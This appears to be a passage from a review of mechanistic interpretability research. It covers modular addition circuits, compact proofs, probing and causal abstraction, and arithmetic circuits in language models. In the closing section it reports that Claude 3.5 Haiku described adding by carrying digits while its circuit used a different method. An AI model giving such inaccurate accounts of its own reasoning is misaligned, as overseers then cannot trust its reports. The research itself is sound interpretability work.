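| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong candidate scores higher than 53, which is far below the correct answer's score. The number 150 never appears in this calculation, and no step checks whether a sum has passed 112.

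### The evidence in one network

The network has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on the rest.

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list of 113 numbers has 56 frequencies to consider. The embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of these, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as a and b changed. The researchers reasonably call this evidence suggestive, since it shows that the network represents numbers on circles but not what it does with them.

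The output weights, a single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores, provide more evidence. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this matrix from ten waves over the candidates, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55 per cent. Each wave is paired with a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the activations along that direction followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. The MLP thus supplies the two quantities that the third step needs, and the output matrix multiplies them by the cosine and sine of wc. Across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c, a weighted sum of the five cosines in the formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

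The second step multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its attention weights by the values it copies. In two of the four heads, both the attention weights and the values were waves of the same frequency, which gives products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly strengthened the original waves. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed formulas built from such products at a single frequency.

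Nanda and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent.
- Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27. A uniform guess over 113 answers would give 4.73.
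- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

The description leaves out about 5 per cent of the variance in the scores. This remainder is unlikely to come from another method of addition, because the network gives slightly better answers without it.

Nanda and colleagues also used the description to detect learning that test results did not show. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data, but its answers to other pairs stayed poor until about pass 9,400 and then improved abruptly, a pattern known as grokking. When the researchers measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, they found that the circular method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The network lost what it had memorised during the abrupt improvement. Barez and colleagues consider grokking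 the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of hidden progress.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same procedure with other frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the starting weights. However, Nanda and colleagues did not compare their description with a competing one that also places numbers on circles.

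### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a rival. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant value. Both solved the task and placed numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer used the procedure above, which they call the clock algorithm. The constant-attention network, whose heads can't multiply their inputs, used another method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

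The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 2 sit at 30° and 60°, so their midpoint lies at 45°. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Doubling either angle gives 90°, the position of 3, which is the right answer to both sums. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, and the region around each line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

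The midpoints differ in their distance from the centre, and this distance carries over into the score:

score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5. The clock algorithm lacks this factor and gives both correct answers a score of 1. The factor is zero when two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, so the model needs other frequencies to distinguish the two sums.

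Since both networks answer correctly, Zhong and colleagues compared the size of the scores. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

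The choice of algorithm depends on details of the architecture. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Many other networks used neither algorithm. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34 per cent of those with one layer had circular embeddings by a strict criterion, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. The description "it adds angles on a circle" is therefore a finding about particular networks and can't be inferred from the task or from the fact that a small transformer has learned it.

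### How the neurons double an angle

Neither account explained how the MLP performs its step of the computation. Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the MLP and confirmed that the output angle was twice the input angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP does this doubling in pizza networks.

Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron in these networks responds to midpoints within 90° of a preferred angle, most strongly at that angle. Its output weights are largest for answers at twice the preferred angle, so a neuron with a preferred angle of 45° most strongly supports the answer at 90°. A neuron with a preferred angle of 225° supports the same answer, because 450° is the same position as 90°. Because the preferred angles are spread fairly evenly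 round the circle, the neurons' contributions add up to the required cosine and the remainder largely cancels.

In mathematical terms, the neurons approximate an integral. If φ is a neuron's angle, then

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

over a full circle. A computer can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this sum came within 3 to 5 per cent of the integral. They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

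The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in this pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula only 86 per cent. Anyone who compared only the scores with the two formulas would have picked the wrong algorithm. The clock formula fitted better because most neurons also had a weaker component at twice the main frequency. On the clock, doubling the frequency puts both 10 and 4 at 240°, and both 11 and 5 at 300°. The numbers in each pair were opposite each other and now coincide, so the pairs' midpoints are far from the centre and easy to tell apart. The second frequency thus strengthens the scores where the pizza method is weakest, making the totals resemble those of a clock network.

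*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also shows that a good fit alone can't distinguish the two algorithms. On artificial data made with either algorithm, the waves of the other explained 81 per cent of the variance. The paper then applied Zhong and colleagues' distance measure to its own networks, which add modulo 31. The values, between 0.976 and 0.990, were clear evidence for the clock.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of a more general method, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from several remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves 37, 45 and 53 nearly tied, frequency 35 then eliminates 45, and frequency 52 eliminates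 53. Each frequency narrows the candidates, whether the network adds the angles directly or doubles the angle of a midpoint. The description "it intersects several sets of candidates" therefore fits both clock and pizza networks, while "it multiplies sines and cosines" fits only clock networks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

All this evidence leaves room for judgement about how good a fit must be. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure, based on how short a proof the explanation allows that the network is accurate, and how much accuracy the proof guarantees. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a great deal of computation. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof.

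Gross and colleagues studied networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. Their explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 63 gets roughly 40 times the weight of 60. They turned this explanation into proofs that use it to different degrees, and averaged the results over 151 networks.

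| Basis of the proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splitting the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the whole explanation (best result) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation omits. Suppose the explanation omits a small term in the attention scores. An ablation that sets the term to zero might show no change, but the proof must allow for the term taking its most harmful possible value on every input. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same type gave better guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

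Yip and colleagues similarly tested their integral. They proved, without running all the inputs, that its error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation carries some information, but these bounds are far above the 3 to 5 per cent error they measured. Part of the gap arises because errors at neighbouring neurons cancel, and they had no way to prove how much without heavy computation.

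Compact proofs can also help decide between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two different ways, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either explanation. They then found structure that both had overlooked and combined the two. With the new explanation, they could prove that 45 per cent of their networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. The lack of such a proof for the other 55 per cent does not show that the explanation is false for those networks, since it may only be incomplete.

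### Other small networks

The circular method also appears outside transformers that add. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric combination in an image-generating network that had learned modular addition from pictures.

Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication, unlike those trained on addition, use all frequencies with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock account to this task through discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3. This agrees with 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves remainder 3. A method can thus look disordered until researchers list the numbers by exponent instead of in their usual order.

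Some researchers design networks to be readable. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) restricted a one-layer transformer to vectors of two numbers so that they could plot its embeddings, queries, keys and values. The input is a sequence of plus signs and numbers from 0 to 10, and after each plus sign the model must output the most recent even number, so the correct output after "5 3 8 7 +" is 8.

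In the drawing of the trained network, the even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers are bunched in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both. The position vectors are arranged in order from earliest to latest. At a plus sign, the query lies close to the keys of even numbers, and the position vectors let the head favour the latest one. The head copies that number's value, which moves the running vector into the region where the output layer predicts that number. The drawing can therefore be fairly described as "It looks back for the latest even number and copies it."

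### Why large models have not met this standard

These analyses depended on conditions that large language models do not offer. The correct answer to every input was known, there were few enough inputs to try them all, each network did only one job, and mathematicians had already worked out the relevant theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network need not implement the textbook formula literally, but researchers used the formula to decide which internal quantities to look for. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary of a report. Large language models do represent numbers partly as waves, but finding the waves is only the first of the steps above.

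Another obstacle is the amount of manual work, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledge was large for their analysis. They also acknowledge that their measures suit only small networks on this one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the same bottleneck for compact proofs, which researchers had to write by hand for every network and task. The paper outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of many layers into one shared set of features. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers, but for the whole model the possible errors were so large that the bound guaranteed nothing. One reason is that features interact. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total feature input, so a proof that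 follows one feature at a time omits most of what the neuron receives.

The remaining problem is how small errors combine, and more labour may not solve it. In a single-layer network, Gross and colleagues found that approximating a product of four matrices gave a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, a large model might follow a described procedure very closely without anyone being able to prove it this way.

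## Base-digit extraction and price comparison: testing a formula against hidden states

Researchers traced a formula for modular addition through a network's weights, but they can rarely do this in larger networks. Instead, they often argue from the formula's quantities alone. For example, if probes can read a formula's three intermediate results from a model's activations, researchers may conclude that the model works through the formula. Two studies tested descriptions of this kind on simple tasks, finding a digit of a number in another base and checking whether a price lies within a range.

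### A formula whose steps probes can read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a single digit of a number N written in base B. The prompt also gives the digit's position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and every higher position holds 0. One formula covers all cases:

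digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. The steps below use N = 255 and B = 16.

| D | Bᴰ | N / Bᴰ | Rounded down | Remainder after division by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

A precise candidate description of such a network is therefore "It raises the base to a power, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder."

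Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks gave the exact answer 99.83 per cent of the time on average for combinations of number and base held out of the training data, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

Linear probes could predict every quantity in the formula from the hidden states. The table gives the best scores on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The last column gives scores for the same kind of regression using N, B and D instead of the hidden states.

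| Quantity | Where the probe did best | From activations | From N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | position of D, first layer | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ, before or after rounding | position of D, third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | second output position, last layer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities even peak in the order in which the formula uses them. But Darade and Thorat also probed the same networks before training and could already read the intermediate quantities to a substantial extent, in some cases almost as well as after training. An untrained network has not learned to divide, but its random weights mix the three inputs into hundreds of different numbers, which a regression can combine into a good estimate of a quotient. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

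### What the output positions read

To test whether the network uses these quantities, Darade and Thorat studied how information gets from the position of D to the two positions where the network produces its answer. They first blocked attention along this route in different sets of layers. Blocking it in the first layer alone did not reduce accuracy. Blocking it in the first two layers cut accuracy to 73 per cent, and blocking it in all ten cut it to 32 per cent.

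Blocking the route from the top layer down gave a different result. With it blocked in the top eight layers, the networks still got 91 per cent right, although the output positions could no longer read the states from which the quotient was easiest to decode. Blocking it in the second layer as well reduced accuracy to 35 per cent. The output positions therefore depend mainly on information they read in the early layers. That information could still have been a quotient, because the probes also did fairly well on those layers.

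In the decisive test, Darade and Thorat ran the network on a source prompt but replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from D's position with those from a run on a donor prompt. They left everything else unchanged. Suppose the correct answer to the source prompt is 15 (digit 1 of 255 in base 16) and the correct answer to the donor prompt is 6 (digit 1 of 100 in base 16). If D's position passes on the rounded quotient, the output positions receive 6 instead of 15, and the answer should change to 6.

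When the donor differed only in N or only in B, no answers changed. When it differed only in D, 99.84 per cent of the answers switched to the donor's. The output positions therefore obtain from D's position which digit to extract, but nothing about N or B that affects the answer. They do not use the quotient, although it is present at D's position.

In these tests D comes last, just before the marker where the answer begins. Because a transformer passes information only forward, no earlier position can hold a quantity that depends on D. If the quotient does not come from D's position, the network must combine N, B and D at the output positions. A search for a smaller set of sufficient connections also suggested this. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still answered 93 per cent of the prompts correctly, and N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes.

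Darade and Thorat conclude only that one route does not carry the intermediate results that the probes found on it. They do not rule out that the network carries out the formula, since they did not work out what happens at the output positions, where it might still divide and take a remainder. They suggest that the quotient might appear at D's position anyway because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at the output may also run elsewhere as a by-product.

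### Causal abstraction

Swapping the contents of one route tests only one claim about a network, but causal abstraction, the theory behind such swaps, gives the conditions for a whole algorithm to match the network. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing some from others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are the quantities in the description.

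In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present, two maps connect the models. The map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

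τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. A constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own, non-overlapping group of network variables.

Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. They patch a variable Z in the run on a base input b with its value from the run on a source input s, once in the algorithm A and once in the network N, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree:

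IIA = (1 / |X|²) × Σ [N(b, Z from s) = A(b, Z from s)]

Here X is the set of inputs, the sum runs over all pairs of b and s, and the square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers estimate the formula's value from a random sample of pairs.

### Two comparisons in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, all below ten dollars, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount lay within the range. Alpaca got 85 per cent of these questions right. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that always answer correctly and measured how well each one matched the model's activations.

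A variable such as "the amount is above the lower limit" may be spread over many neurons and mixed with other information. Wu and colleagues therefore searched for a rotation R of the 4,096-number activation that makes a block of coordinates behave like the variable. Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, adjusts R step by step until swapping the block changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. It also learns the block's size.

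As an example, take the algorithm that makes two comparisons and answers yes if both come out true.

- In the base prompt, the range is 4.00 to 9.00 and the amount is 2.00. The amount is not above the lower limit, but it is below the upper one. The answer is no.
- In the source prompt, the range is 1.30 to 8.55 and the amount is 9.50. The amount is above the lower limit, but not below the upper one. The answer is no.

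If the base run takes the result of the lower-limit comparison from the source run, both comparisons are true and the algorithm returns yes. In the model, the intervention has four steps.

1. Run Alpaca on both prompts and record the activations at the same layer and token, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
2. Multiply both by R.
3. Overwrite the block for the lower-limit comparison in the rotated base activation with the same block from the source.
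4. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, put it back into the base run and let the model finish.

If Alpaca now outputs "yes", the pair counts as a match. Both original outputs were "no", so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would not produce a match.

The same pair can also be used to distinguish between algorithms. A rival algorithm might compute the midpoint of the range and check whether the amount is within half the range's width of it. The base range has a half-width of 2.50, and the source range has a midpoint of 4.925. If the source midpoint replaces the base midpoint, the amount of 2.00 is 2.925 away from it, which is more than 2.50, so this algorithm still returns no.

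| Algorithm | Variable that Wu and colleagues looked for | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | the results of both comparisons | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | the two limits as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are compatible because one doesn't specify how the model handles the upper limit. Both did far better than the other two. The matches were concentrated in a few places, mainly around layer 10 shortly after the amount, and then at the last token before the answer.

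A rotation with 16.8 million entries can fit many patterns by chance, so the tests on changed prompts matter more than the scores on the original ones. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. As a control, they ran the search on an untrained network of the same design. The best score was 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer, and it dropped to zero on the changed prompts.

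There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Alpaca's answer depends on comparing the amount with the limits. But the description leaves out how the model compares two prices, and the procedure it describes never errs, although the model gets 15 per cent of the questions wrong. On a set of questions that Alpaca got wrong, the match for the two-comparison algorithm was 0.71. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect score would identify one correct structure, and that there may be others.

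### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not say that the map from activations to variables must be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may recode the activations in any way they like, as long as the recoding is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

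- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, one neuron each and in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

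Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

The proof works because the recoding itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so a recoding can give every input its own value in each coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, and a lookup table can map that coordinate to the value of any variable the algorithm needs.

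Suppose the recoded activation is (0.137, 0.552) for the prompt with the amount 2.00 and (0.862, 0.291) for the one with 9.50, and the first coordinate represents the lower-limit comparison. Replacing the first coordinate for 2.00 with the one for 9.50 gives (0.862, 0.552), a combination that no input produces without a swap. The recoding is still undefined there, so its designer can choose which activation the combination represents. The algorithm requires a yes, so the designer picks an activation that makes the network output yes, which exists by the third assumption. The proof repeats this for every possible swap, one layer at a time. There are always enough unused activations to keep the recoding reversible.

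The recoding is a lookup table that already contains the right response to every swap, so the result doesn't depend on how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the recoding as extreme overfitting.

A lookup table of this kind might exist only in theory, so Sutter and colleagues also trained recodings. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear the second time in the same order as the first. The networks were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear recoding, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100 per cent. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies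 only to networks that solve the task.

With rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This seems to favor keeping the maps linear, but Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. However, their linear maps also sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too. In Alpaca, the best score was likewise above the model's accuracy, at 0.90 compared with 0.85. Wu and colleagues attributed this to swaps sometimes putting the model in a better state.

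Sutter and colleagues use the word "dilemma" because linear maps can miss information that a network stores in another form, while flexible maps can find an algorithm that is not there. Researchers had the same dispute about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, shows this with small networks. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

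Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They then started with two candidate algorithms instead, and looked for places in the network where swaps had the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, the outputs were not enough to choose between the candidates, but here the swaps weren't either.

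When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Large language models have far more neurons but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many interpretations they allow. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because its circuit has one more neuron than another's.

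*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one way to match the variables of a single algorithm to a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Incompatible explanations are a problem, though, when the goal is to learn which procedure the network follows.

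### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues, one of whom led the development of these methods, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction worthless. They grant that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible recoding, however strange, makes the algorithm fit. Such a match at least lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they consider this a minimal sense of "implements" and deny that every such match explains what the network does.

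They illustrate the gap with a small circuit. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Their circuit instead computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It also compares the objects in the first pair, but doesn't use the result.

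A researcher can still find the obvious algorithm in this circuit by recoding its values. The circuit doesn't compute the comparison of the second pair, but the result can be worked out from the first comparison and the final answer. The second pair has the same result as the first if the final answer is yes, and the opposite result if it is no. However, to change the first comparison in the recoded version, the researcher has to rewrite how the circuit computes its final answer, so the intervention alters the mechanism as well as a value.

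Like the unused comparison, the quotient in the base-digit network was present but unused. Because that network almost always answers correctly, as the theorem requires, some recoding would probably make the division formula fit it too. The network would then implement the formula in the minimal sense. This does not affect Darade and Thorat's finding, because they swapped the network's own keys and values and did not train a recoding.

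Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation has to predict what a system will do in cases nobody has examined yet. They imagine a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work with arrows that point up or down, once the child can tell the two directions apart. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handle altered versions of a task. The price question could be altered, for example, by switching to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

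To test a proposed algorithm, a researcher has to change something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names or the currency. Testing on unseen examples of the same kind is not enough, since the flexible recodings passed that test even in untrained models. When Sutter and colleagues trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. The alignment in Alpaca, by contrast, held for new price ranges and a new answer format.

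Geiger and colleagues leave open which recodings to allow. They defend linear maps as a sensible default, because later layers can easily use what a linear map can read, and in 2025 they knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores in a non-linear form. Some small recurrent networks do use a non-linear form, storing a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in a sequence in the vector's length.

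In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept already has its own block of coordinates, and ask which recodings are certain to preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. They find that this guarantee holds for any reversible recoding inside a block, linear or not, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, but not for recodings that mix blocks. Suppose two coordinates x₁ and x₂, each representing a different concept, are each 0 or 1, and a recoding replaces x₁ with a value that is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying x₂ into the new coordinate, so a setting that was fixed now depends on the other concept. The result helps once a researcher knows which coordinates belong together, but it does not provide a way to find them.

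## Two-digit addition: the model's own account and the circuit found

Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers with its own explanation of how it does so. They asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Their attribution graph shows that the model used a different method.

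### Two paths to 95

To learn what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. In a grid of these sums, a feature for "the total is about 92" appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "the first number ends in 6" appears as evenly spaced stripes. With these labels, the graph for 36 + 59 can be read in four steps.

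1. Some features represent roughly how large each number is, and others represent its last digit.
2. On the size path, the features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, the features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.
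4. Both paths activate features for a sum of 95, and these raise the probability of "95".

The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough size and the last digit together determine the answer. No step has to carry a one from the units to the tens. The estimate can be inexact, but it has to be close enough. If it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95.

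The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a single feature can't respond to every way of making a given sum without also responding to other sums. A feature adds one contribution from the first number to one from the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these use the same four contributions, although neither makes 5.

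The researchers checked the graph by suppressing features in the model. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 should likewise have given 92, as if both had ended in 6, but the model answered 91. The graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which features belong to which path than for predicting the exact effect of changing a digit.

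The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't explicitly state a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960, the model predicted the year as 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. The model had therefore not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

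Because the method takes attention patterns as given, the graph doesn't show how the model decides which digits to bring to the equals sign. Lindsey and colleagues also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation or a table requires addition. They traced how the model produced the answer, 95, but not how it produced the explanation that followed.

### Other accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they used patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on all four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLPs were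 enough for correct answers.

One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. On prompts where a rule applied, switching off all the neurons for that rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer.

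Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the model makes mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, so the model did not lack rules for them. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly process in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the time. In their account, the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

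a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

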